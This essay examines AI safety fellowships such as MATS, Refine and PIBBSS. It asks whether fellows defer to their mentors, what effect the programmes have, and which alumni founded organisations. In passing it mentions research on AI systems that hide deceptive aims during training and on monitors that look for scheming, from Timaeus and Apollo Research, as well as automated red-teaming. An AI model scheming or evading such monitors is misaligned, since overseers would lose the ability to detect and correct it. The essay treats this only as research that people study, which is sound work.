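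Companies can narrow research without running a fellowship. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, mostly commenting on how the work would look. Researchers who expected a refusal wondered why they should start the project. Many researchers also believe they have to join a company to study the most capable models, which adds to this pressure. Demand from companies can also change quickly. Google DeepMind said in late 2025 that it was cutting back some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. MATS had already reduced the subject's share of its research by then, so at least that change was not simply a response to DeepMind's decision.

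The influence of donors is harder to assess. The database lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, but this is weak evidence against Hendrycks's explanation because money for training programmes is counted under field-building, which totals $326 million. A donor who paid for a cohort full of interpretability fellows would not show up as a supporter of interpretability. The database also leaves out Anthropic's spending on its own research, the other half of Hendrycks's explanation. The compiler estimates that governments have given more than philanthropists since about 2023, so the field now depends less on the judgement of a single donor.

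No study isolates the effect of fellowships from these other causes, but a rough calculation puts an upper limit on one cohort's direct effect. About 44% of the 63 MATS fellows in winter 2023–24, or 28 people, worked on interpretability, when the field had around 500 technical researchers. Even if all 28 stayed in the subject and none would have chosen it without MATS, they would have raised interpretability's share of the field by about five percentage points. The likely effect was smaller, because many applicants already wanted to do interpretability. Several such cohorts could still have had a substantial effect, and the calculation leaves out anyone the fellows went on to influence.

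That winter's cohort would be a good one to compare with applicants who narrowly missed a place, because MATS changed its mix of topics soon afterwards. If the interpretability fellows kept publishing on interpretability for much longer than those applicants did, the fellowship would be the more likely cause.

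## Do fellows remain dependent on their mentors?

A former fellow who still works on a mentor's subject years later may have examined it and found it worthwhile, or may never have learned to judge it for themselves. *Intellectual dependence* means adopting a mentor's judgement about what matters and what will work without being able to test it. *Material dependence* means needing something the mentor controls, such as a reference, a job, co-authorship of a paper or an endorsement for the fellowship extension.

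Fellows may depend on a mentor for career support, for judgment, or for both. One fellow may privately think the mentor's agenda is a dead end but keep quiet until the mentor has written a reference. Another may have a doctorate, a grant and no need of a reference, and still repeat the mentor's forecasts about AI. Outside funding would free the first fellow to disagree openly, but it would not make the second think more independently.

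### Should newcomers defer?

In May 2023, Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* responded to critics who thought that fast-growing programmes were filling AI safety with "naive or overly deferent viewpoints". A commenter objected that these two complaints conflict, because people can hold naive views as a result of deferring too little. Kidd replied by explaining how he thought one problem led to the other.

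If no newcomers learn the experts' models, meaning their detailed pictures of how AI works and what might go wrong, they can explore freely but miss out on what experienced researchers know. The field fills with naive, overconfident opinions and probably produces fewer useful original ideas, since novices keep making the same basic mistakes. A programme can prevent this by choosing people who are good at absorbing a mentor's models and encouraging them to do so. For this reason, MATS had generally not accepted fellows without a mentor.

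But if everyone absorbs their mentors' mental models and defers to them, the field gets locked into its existing paradigms and nobody criticizes the underlying assumptions. MATS's advice to fellows was "download but don't defer". The programme therefore also needs ways to make fellows examine those assumptions and argue with each other.

MATS took several measures against excessive deference to mentors. A month into the in-person phase, it required fellows to submit a research plan justifying their projects. It also invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another. Fellows usually shared an office with their stream, so MATS tried to split the streams up for housing and discussion groups. Several fellows switched mentors when their interests diverged. The staff who supported fellows did not evaluate them, so fellows could raise problems they wouldn't take to their mentor. This last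 measure addresses material dependence, while most of the others address intellectual dependence.

The commenter thought discouraging deference was worse than making it the starting point, and attributed the field's naive opinions partly to newcomers learning research skills and taste from each other. The commenter also argued that if the field is making progress, it must have more and more people whom beginners ought to defer to, at least at first. The commenter wanted more mentors who were willing to teach and didn't think of deference as bad.

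Kidd and the commenter both want fellows to begin by learning from a mentor. Kidd counts on other fellows to challenge the mentor's assumptions, while the commenter sees them as a source of bad assumptions.

An invented example shows what each side gets right. Suppose a mentor is right 70% of the time about whether a research direction will work, and an untrained newcomer is right 55% of the time. If eleven newcomers ignore the mentor and take a majority vote, they are right about 63% of the time, so they would do better to defer. Now suppose they learn enough from the mentor to each be right 65% of the time, but still judge independently. Their majority is then right about 85% of the time, even though each of them is slightly less accurate than the mentor.

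The 85% figure depends on the eleven making their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all learned from one mentor. If they picked up the mentor's blind spots along with the skill, the advantage over deferring to the mentor shrinks. That is a good reason to house fellows with people from other streams, whose mentors have different blind spots.

The commenter's argument from progress works better for technique than for problem framing. An experienced interpretability researcher can show a fellow that a method fails, but nobody can yet show whether interpretability will make far more capable systems safe. Experts also disagree about which problems matter most, so a fellow who deferred to them as a group would be uncertain. Fellows who defer to one mentor instead adopt a view that many other experts reject, and they might have adopted a different one if another stream had offered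 them a place.

Kidd's remedies have little evidence behind them. MATS reports that fellows in summer 2023, the cohort that followed his post, rated their improvement at 7.0 out of 10 for revising their research direction independently and 5.9 for developing a theory of change. These scores are respectable but self-reported, and someone who has completely absorbed a mentor's taste may feel very independent when using it.

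### The extension

Fellows have the most reason to defer to their mentors at the start, when they know least. The main programme ends after ten to twelve weeks, so fellows are most likely to stop deferring during the extension, if they stop at all.

In spring 2024, 50 fellows applied for a four-month extension and MATS accepted 36, according to MATS. Those 36 were about 57% of the previous winter's cohort. MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, whether the fellow had secured independent funding, and a research plan, which former fellows and other contractors graded. The rules have since changed:

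| | Spring 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Mentor's role | Endorsement | Endorsement |
| Funding | Fellows found their own | MATS arranges it |
| Review of the fellow's work | Graded research plan | Double-blind review of work from the main programme |
| Applicants accepted | 72% | About 80% |

In May 2026, MATS advertised that over 80% of fellows receive an extension, though elsewhere it has put the share at three-quarters. By either figure, a larger share of fellows continue now than in 2024.

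Mentors usually had less contact with fellows during the 2024 extension. Former participants advised the next group to expect this and to discuss beforehand how much help the mentor would give. One fellow, Sara Price, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because it left more time to explore independently and to work with people from other streams. Others felt isolated. Fellows who see less of their mentors have to make more decisions alone, whether or not they are ready.

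Sixteen fellows answered a survey near the end. Most were unsure about their career direction, including which research agendas were most promising. Fellows who had simply adopted a mentor's agenda would probably have had fewer doubts about this. Eighteen answered another survey about five months after the extension. A third were doing independent research, but three people had no job or other paid position. MATS thought the move from a supervised programme into industry commonly caused such difficulties.

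The change in funding has made fellows less dependent on donors and possibly more dependent on mentors. Finding a grant was hard, and MATS reported that funding became a bigger obstacle for fellows during the winter 2023–24 programme. But getting a grant meant that somebody outside MATS had judged the project. Fellows now get the money through MATS and still need their mentor's endorsement. According to MATS, they also need that endorsement to do the extension remotely.

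MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply, so mentors can't be refusing their endorsement very often. But the requirement could still affect how fellows behave. A fellow who decides in week six that the project is misguided has to raise this with the person whose endorsement they may need for another year of funding.

The review of fellows' work could protect someone whose mentor is unenthusiastic, as long as the reviewers don't just agree with the mentors. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the scores for research plans with mentors' ratings of the same fellows. The rank correlation between the two (1 if they put fellows in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated) was 0.23 for 72 fellows in winter 2024–25, 0.11 for 98 in summer 2025 and 0.06 for 86 in winter 2026.

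The reviewers were clearly not repeating the mentors' opinions. They may have been judging something different, such as whether the project would reduce risk, or their scores may have been mostly noise. Plan scores also had almost no correlation with whether fellows later published (between −0.03 and 0.08). A fellow therefore gets a second opinion, but possibly a rather random one, and its value depends on how much weight MATS gives it relative to a mentor's lukewarm endorsement.

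### Papers, contacts and jobs

Fellows can remain materially dependent on their mentors after the extension, since employers in the field put so much trust in a mentor's reference. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of fellows considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment, so co-authoring a mentor's next paper could help them. Mentors and their colleagues also hire people. One respondent to the 2024 survey of former fellows was about to pause a doctorate to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic.

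Fellows depend less on a mentor if other senior people know their work. MATS reported that in the same survey, 63% said they had met a research collaborator through the program and 54% a mentor or adviser. But 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey asked about, and 46% said they would benefit from more connections to collaborators. A long relationship with a mentor doesn't necessarily mean dependence. One former fellow had been in "continuous productive research dialogue" with a mentor for almost two years, which could also describe two colleagues.

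MATS's new Residency could give experienced researchers more independence. One of its tracks, Incubation, is for people founding a new agenda or organization, and MATS says this track doesn't suit anyone who wants to join or extend an existing agenda. The first residents start in early 2027.

### Students and mentors in other sciences

Studies of university scientists have far larger samples than any study of fellowships. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) examined whether mathematicians copy their mentors in the number of students they train. For 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, they compared the real record of who mentored whom with versions in which students who graduated in the same year swapped mentors at random. The random versions showed how many students each group would train if their mentor made no difference.

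Mathematicians whose mentors trained fewer than three students went on to train 37% more students than expected. When mentors trained ten or more, the students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer. Busy mentors may have given each student less time as their careers went on, or less ambitious students may have sought out older mentors. Either way, students don't simply become copies of their mentors, but the study only counted students and didn't measure whether they kept their mentors' ideas.

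Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, looked at ideas more directly, following 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. Talented students tend to find talented mentors, so they compared mentors who were alike on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, until one of them won a prize. Students who had trained with the winner before the prize were about 2.1 times as likely as the other mentors' students to win a prize themselves.

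The most successful students worked on different topics from their mentors. If the study's measure of topic difference runs from 0 to 1, a 0.1 increase was associated with about 20% higher odds of winning a prize and 35% higher odds of election to the US National Academy of Sciences. Students who wrote all their papers with their mentor had lower odds of winning a prize than those who wrote none with their mentor. The odds were 78% lower according to the paper's text and 94% lower according to its regression table.

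These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of independence. Prizewinners tend to have long, productive careers, which give them more time to move away from a mentor's topics. The share of their papers written with the mentor also falls as their total number of papers rises. Ma and colleagues adjusted for citations and the number of co-authors, but this removes only part of the problem.

*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) seems at first to contradict this. The study covered 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who each had a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. It measured how similar each scientist's work was to each mentor's by comparing the wording of abstracts published before the end of training, excluding papers they wrote together. Scientists whose work was closer to each mentor's were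 more likely to stay in research and train someone themselves. But they did better when the two mentors' work was dissimilar.

The two studies measure different kinds of success. Staying close to a mentor may help a young scientist get a post, while working independently may help an established one become famous. However, Liénard and colleagues also found that scientists whose later papers were similar to their postdoctoral mentor's work were more likely to stay in research. Their results suggest that people gain most from combining what two different mentors taught them. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields. They found that having several supervisors helped, but that having intellectually diverse supervisors made both great success and complete failure more likely.

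Studies of successful students can also mislead by leaving out the people who quit, and surveys of former fellows have the same weakness. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, used records of 309,654 scientists to compare the largest quarter of research groups with the smallest. In the 1990s, students from the large groups were 30% to 40% less likely to train anyone themselves. Those who did had more students and citations than their counterparts from small groups. Anyone who looked only at these survivors would conclude that large groups were better for students.

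### From a doctorate to three months

These findings may not apply to fellowships. A doctoral student spends years with a supervisor, while a MATS fellow spends about three months with a mentor, or up to fifteen with the longest extension. The shorter period could make fellows less dependent, because they have less time to absorb a mentor's judgement, or more dependent, because they have less time to learn to do without it.

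Many fellows have also had a supervisor before the fellowship. In the 2024 survey, 40% of respondents had a master's degree as their highest qualification and 20% had a doctorate. A physicist who joins an interpretability stream resembles the scientists who drew on two dissimilar mentors, and may be less likely to defer to a mentor than someone straight out of a bachelor's degree.

Success also means something different in AI safety. Several of these studies count scientists who never train a student as dropouts. By that standard, most former fellows who join a company's safety team would count as failures, however good their research. A fellow who joins the mentor's team may also keep writing papers with the mentor simply because the team publishes together.

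### Do former fellows keep publishing with their mentors?

Nobody seems to have published a study of this. MATS tracks former fellows' publications and reports some results in *Do application features predict post-program publications?* Among summer 2024 fellows, 26 of the 42 who didn't do the extension had published at least one paper, compared with 31 of the 33 who did. Mentors helped decide who got an extension, so some of the gap reflects who was chosen. The analysis counts papers and citations but doesn't report who the co-authors were or what the papers were about.

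Researchers could start a proper study from the tracker. They would take every fellow from the older cohorts, including those who had stopped publishing, and collect their papers and forum posts. Posts matter because LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication in the 2024 survey. The researchers would count only work published from about a year after the fellow leaves MATS, since papers from the fellowship can take that long to appear.

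The study would need to measure what share of a former fellow's papers the mentor co-authored. It would also need to measure how closely the fellow's other papers resemble what the mentor published before the fellowship, compared with the work of other mentors in the same track. The mentor's later papers are excluded because they might resemble the fellow's only because the mentor followed the fellow into a new subject. Making the same comparison for applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how much of the resemblance would have arisen without the fellowship.

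A former fellow who stops writing papers with the mentor but stays on the mentor's topics may still depend on the mentor for ideas. One who keeps writing with the mentor on new topics is more likely to depend on the mentor's funding or reputation, or may enjoy the collaboration. Some fellows have left their mentors' agendas, and a study that tracked both coauthors and topics would show how common that is.

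Fellows who stay on their mentor's topic may be deferring to the mentor or may have considered the agenda and agreed with it. It is easier to tell which when a mentor publicly gives up on an agenda. Former fellows who had judged the agenda for themselves should react much as other researchers on the topic do, with some leaving and some staying to defend it. If they instead leave together soon after the mentor does, while researchers with other mentors mostly stay, they had probably been relying on the mentor's judgement.

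## Have fellows founded research directions of their own?

Some former fellows left their mentors' agendas early enough to start their own organizations. A new organization may work on a new problem or use a new method, but sometimes only the institution is new. For example, a fellow who leaves an interpretability stream to start a company that sells the mentor's technique has founded an institution but not a research direction.

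### Jesse Hoogland and Timaeus

Jesse Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health technology start-up before he joined Evan Hubinger's stream in winter 2022–23. The stream worked on deceptive AI, systems that behave well in training while hiding other aims. By October 2023, Hoogland and three colleagues had launched Timaeus, a research organization that studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they learn.

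Their approach comes from *singular learning theory*, a branch of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe. In a simple statistical model, each setting of the adjustable numbers produces different behaviour. But in many neural networks, doubling the strength of the connection into a unit and halving the connection out of it gives exactly the same answers. Models with this kind of redundancy are called *singular*. Some of a network's possible solutions have much more redundancy around them than others, and the theory measures this with the *learning coefficient*, λ. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that a wide range of nearby settings works almost equally well.

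Watanabe showed how an idealized learner trades accuracy against simplicity. For a group of similar settings, the cost is roughly:

cost = *n* × *L* + λ × ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average error per example, and ln is the natural logarithm. The learner favours whichever group has the lowest score. In an invented example, a crude solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while a refined one has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 20. With 1,000 examples, the crude solution scores about 135 and the refined one about 228. With 20,000 examples, the scores are about 2,050 and 1,998, so the learner favours the refined solution. It switches suddenly at around 14,000 examples, in a *phase transition* like water freezing.

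*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) proposed using phase transitions to understand real networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually start with a finished network and try to work out what its parts do. In *developmental interpretability*, they instead follow the network through training and look for the moments when new parts appear, as a biologist might study an embryo to understand an adult animal. One of the paper's motivating examples was the induction head, a part of a language model that spots a repeated sequence and continues it.

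Hoogland and colleagues were working on a problem that came partly from Hubinger. They hoped to notice when a network was becoming deceptive and then intervene or stop the training. But their method was new to AI safety and very different from anything on the list of problems Hubinger had given his first trainees. Hoogland had started exploring it during the fellowship, in a post called *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. Hubinger mentored him on the post, though a mentor who insisted on his own agenda might have stopped him from pursuing the method.

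Hoogland had help founding the direction. His post thanks Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who already knew the theory well and became Timaeus's research director. PIBBSS, the fellowship that recruits from other disciplines, largely credits another Timaeus co-founder, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, with bringing Murfet into the field. Gietelink Oldenziel sits on PIBBSS's board, so PIBBSS has some reason to overstate his role. The person who reported founding Timaeus in MATS's 2024 survey was modest about the fellowship's influence, saying that something like the agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that they had probably brought it forward by more than a year.

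Hoogland also kept his ties to MATS. According to Timaeus, his mentor Hubinger became one of its two advisers, and Hubinger and Ryan Kidd were among the four people who led its first grant of $142,000. Hoogland still relied on Hubinger for money and advice after leaving his method, and Hubinger was evidently willing to fund research unlike his own.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, later called developmental interpretability one of the most interesting agendas in the field, but she pointed out a large gap between Watanabe's theory and real networks. The theory describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting of its parameters, while real networks adjust a single setting a little at a time, and nobody had shown exactly how the two are related. Hoogland and colleagues listed other ways the idea could fail. For instance, important structures might form gradually, or transitions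 might happen so often that following them saves no work.

Timaeus said in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, an application for more funding, that its first round of research had validated the approach. Funding applicants tend to make such claims, but other signs also suggest that the direction has lasted. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* lists it as a separate agenda and estimates 10 to 50 full-time researchers. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. This brings the agenda back towards Hubinger's problem, since an honest system and a deceptive one could pass the same tests.

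Hoogland is now a MATS mentor, according to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*. He first mentored there in winter 2023–24, a year after he was a fellow. This gave the research direction its own stream soon after it began as a departure from another.

### Apollo, Leap Labs and PRISM Eval

Marius Hobbhahn was also one of Hubinger's fellows that winter. He already had doctoral training in machine learning, and during the fellowship he published posts on mechanistic interpretability. He then founded Apollo Research, which studies scheming. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a grant for Apollo to build "black box" monitors, which look for signs of scheming in what an AI agent does and writes, without examining its internals.

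Apollo took its problem almost unchanged from Hubinger's stream. Its new step was to test models for deception, as other groups were already testing them for dangerous abilities. Apollo departed much less from existing work than Hoogland did, but its contribution may have been just as useful, because a field that has identified a danger also needs people to check whether it is happening.

Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". His reason was that founders need to know and trust one another. That reason makes the claim more believable than most testimonials, because an ambitious person can have a good idea alone but still needs to find colleagues. It also means the other fellows may have mattered more to Apollo's founding than the mentor did.

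Jessica Rumbelow, who founded Leap Labs, had a doctorate and several publications on interpretability. She and a collaborator had also made widely discussed findings about language models. ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* describes her plan to build a system that would automate interpretability and work on many kinds of model. She planned to sell it to businesses and use the income to fund long-term research.

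Most mechanistic interpretability at the time involved researchers analyzing one model by hand. Rumbelow also wanted to find out what models learn, but with a general tool instead of a detailed account of one network. She planned to fund the work by selling a product, which was unusual for AI safety. This could free an organization from relying on a small group of donors, although customers may want different research from the kind that reduces catastrophic risk.

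A more recent case is Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had no academic background before MATS. After the fellowship, Feuillade-Montixi tested GPT-4 before its release as a contractor for METR, then co-founded PRISM Eval. PRISM Eval built an automated system for *red-teaming* (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses), which Feuillade-Montixi presented at the Paris AI summit in 2025. The problem and the general method were already familiar from METR and other evaluators, so the main novelty was the automation. Feuillade-Montixi has since moved on to found another company, WeaveMind.

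Thomas Larsen went furthest from his mentors' methods. He worked with two alignment theorists, John Wentworth in summer 2022 and Nate Soares the following winter. After a period at MIRI, he founded the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety legislation. Larsen told MATS that he had previously studied an abstract mathematical theory because he liked maths, and that the programme gave him a much deeper view of the alignment problem. He seems to have adopted his mentors' sense of the danger but decided that politics was a better way to deal with it. He would therefore count as independent of them in a comparison of methods, but perhaps not in a comparison of how they framed the problem.

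### How common are founders?

MATS says about 10% of its former fellows have co-founded an AI safety organization or research team. In January 2026 it counted more than 30 such initiatives, including Atla AI, Theorem Labs, Workshop Labs and Watertight AI. These figures count organizations and teams, so they don't show how many of the founders had a new research problem or method.

Timaeus shows that fellowships don't always reproduce mentors' agendas. It doesn't show how often fellows leave those agendas, and neither do a few famous founders, who are famous partly because they did something unusual. Comparing the founding proposal of each of the 30 or so initiatives with the mentor's earlier papers could give a better estimate. The judges would need to be unaware of which mentor worked with which founder, because they might otherwise see similarities everywhere.

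The rate in a single cohort can look much lower. Of the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension, MATS knew of one who had co-founded a new organization about five months later. Joseph Bloom, who had been in Neel Nanda's stream, co-founded Decode Research. He wrote SAELens, software for splitting a network's activity into parts that are easier to interpret, a technique Nanda's team was also studying. Decode was therefore mostly a new organization pursuing an existing agenda. Five months is a short time to start an organization, and only 18 people answered the later survey, so the true number of founders may be higher.

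Few of those fellows had planned to found anything. Near the end of the extension, almost all survey respondents wanted to join an existing safety organization. Some were interested in starting a new one, but a few worried about finding steady funding or competing with better-funded groups.

Counting founders also leaves out people who pursue their own ideas inside an existing institution. One former fellow told MATS they were back at Imperial College London, trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a doctoral project. Another had about ten projects in mind and planned to start with the quickest. Either might move further from their mentor's agenda than a fellow who founds a company.

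In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that the share of fellows with a strong "Connector" disposition, the kind that starts new lines of research, seemed to have fallen over time. He thought their number had still generally grown, because the programme had expanded and MATS considered variety when it chose mentors. If he is right, a fellow today is less likely than an early one to start an agenda, but MATS still produces more new agendas each year.

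### Would they have founded something anyway?

MATS admits a small fraction of applicants, and it may be selecting people who were already the most likely to found organizations. Hoogland had already started a company, Hobbhahn had done independent alignment research, and Rumbelow had a publication record. The fellowship may still have helped them, but a founding rate of 10% is little evidence of its effect without data on how many similar applicants found organizations after MATS rejects them.

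Founders' own estimates are the main evidence on whether their organisations would exist without MATS, and they vary. The person who reported founding Cadenza Labs told MATS that probably no version of it would have happened otherwise. The respondent for PRISM Eval said that MATS had sped it up by more than six months and made it much better, and that "possibly" no version would have existed without the programme. These answers seem sincere, and the differences between them suggest that the founders thought about the question. But founders can't observe what they would have done without MATS, and only those who had been through the programme answered.

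Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better comparison. In summer 2026, streams ranked 189 people and MATS made offers to 126, leaving 63 near misses. If 10% of the people with offers and 5% of the near misses eventually founded a research direction, there would be about 13 founders in the first group and three in the second. Chance could easily produce that gap, so MATS would have to combine several cohorts to detect a real difference.

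### Programmes built to produce new agendas

Several programs have deliberately tried to produce new research directions. They differ in whether they provide mentors and in what participants are expected to have by the end.

| Scheme | Length | Participants | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | 3 months | Five aspiring independent researchers, without mentors | A new research idea worth funding |
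| PIBBSS, 2022 | 12 weeks | 20 researchers from other disciplines, with 14 mentors | Research linking their discipline to alignment |
| PIBBSS × Iliad residency, 2026 | 6 weeks | Mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists, with mentors | A research proposal to send to funders |
| MATS founding and field-building track, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | Founders and organizers, with founders and directors as mentors | A new organization, programme or project |

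Refine was the most direct attempt to help fellows found their own research directions. Adam Shimi ran it at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, because he thought existing programmes trained people to work on established agendas. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he argued that newcomers held back because they wrongly believed they needed to master advanced mathematics or machine learning, and because hardly anyone gave them feedback. Participants got about $3,000 a month after tax, plus housing. Conjecture said they would spend the first month comparing existing approaches and their assumptions, then two months inventing and testing ideas and discarding most of them. They didn't have to work on the company's agendas or on Shimi's.

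Shimi wanted Refine to produce people with "their own radically different agendas", and by that standard he scored it zero out of five. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that two participants were pursuing their own ideas, though these weren't radically different from established approaches. Another was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one felt they needed more training. The five had published about 25 posts in total, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

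He first blamed the recruitment. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he had little chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have put more weight on applicants' ability to generate ideas and cope with working alone, and should have taught participants earlier to find flaws in existing accounts of the problem. Removing the mentor was not enough to produce variety, because the participants came from the same community as the mentors and had presumably read many of the same things.

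Five people are too few for a firm verdict. Even if each participant had a 20% chance of founding a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. Shimi also wrote his assessment only weeks after the cohort finished. Gietelink Oldenziel was posting as part of Refine in September 2022, according to LessWrong's *Refine*, and a year later he and three others launched Timaeus. Refine may have had little to do with that, but a follow-up after two or three years would have been a fairer assessment.

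Shimi ended the programme after one cohort. He had come to doubt its aim, because training people to find new directions leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment, which is the hardest question. He preferred to work on that question himself. He also thought MATS was doing well, and he had shared some of his ideas with its organizers, including the importance of productive mistakes in science. One participant in MATS's first trial said it had felt more open-ended than the apprenticeship MATS later became.

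PIBBSS looks for variety in the people it admits. Its 20 fellows in 2022 included philosophers, neuroscientists, physicists, biologists and economists, most of whom already had graduate-level research experience. The PIBBSS organizers judged that 6 to 10 of them made interesting progress on promising research. They also thought the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

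The organizers also acknowledged problems. Fellows didn't write up enough of their work during the programme, partly because academics prefer to wait until they have a full paper. Some needed more machine learning than PIBBSS had taught them. The programme also attracted few people from law, political theory or sociology, much as Refine had.

Some of its later fellows did research that few AI safety mentors would have thought to assign. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and 2023 fellow, studied how tort law, which lets people sue over harm, could reduce catastrophic risks from AI. If companies expected to pay for the dangers they create, they would have more reason to be careful. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who later founded Simplex, brought in computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must track to predict a process. Suppose a hidden machine moves between several states and prints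 a symbol at each step. The best predictor keeps a running estimate of how likely each state is. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained the type of network used in language models on symbols like these and found that its internal activity formed a map of those estimates, as the theory predicted.

Weil and Shai each brought a method with them, so their work is novel more because of whom PIBBSS selected than because of what it taught them, as PIBBSS intended. Their cases also show why a mentor needn't make a fellow's work conventional. Some PIBBSS mentors, such as Wentworth and Abram Demski, also mentor at MATS, but a law professor can learn how an alignment researcher frames a problem and still work in law.

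PIBBSS described most of these successes in a request for $3 million, so it had a strong incentive to choose its best examples. It counts Simplex as one of its successes and MATS lists Simplex too, so adding up the organizations that each programme claims would count some of them twice. PIBBSS says it is still recruiting from other fields and that its first winter fellowship runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

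One explicit goal of the residency that PIBBSS ran with Iliad, a group that promotes mathematical research on alignment, was to form a new research group. The residency ran in London from 5 January to 13 February 2026 and paid $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Residents were to finish with a proposal for another 6 to 24 months of support, which Iliad would help them send to funders. According to PIBBSS, the call for applications listed 35 possible directions, 20 of them marked as more developed. Residents who chose one of those 20 could end up joining an existing team. They would have to work out the other 15 themselves.

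Iliad soon replaced the residency with two programmes, a month of teaching and a three-month fellowship with mentors. Iliad's *Announcing* says the fellowship will give people enough time for substantial research. The change suggests that six weeks was too short, and it brings the scheme closer to the apprenticeship model that Shimi had tried to avoid with Refine. The announcement doesn't report how many residents got funding or started a group.

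MATS's founding and field-building track is the newest of these schemes. MATS scheduled the first cohort to end on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to judge what its fellows will found. Kidd had argued a year earlier that the field should launch more "agenda incubators" and named Refine as a model, but the track has the different purpose of helping people start organizations, programmes and projects. A fellow could succeed on it by opening another training programme whose mentors all work on established agendas.
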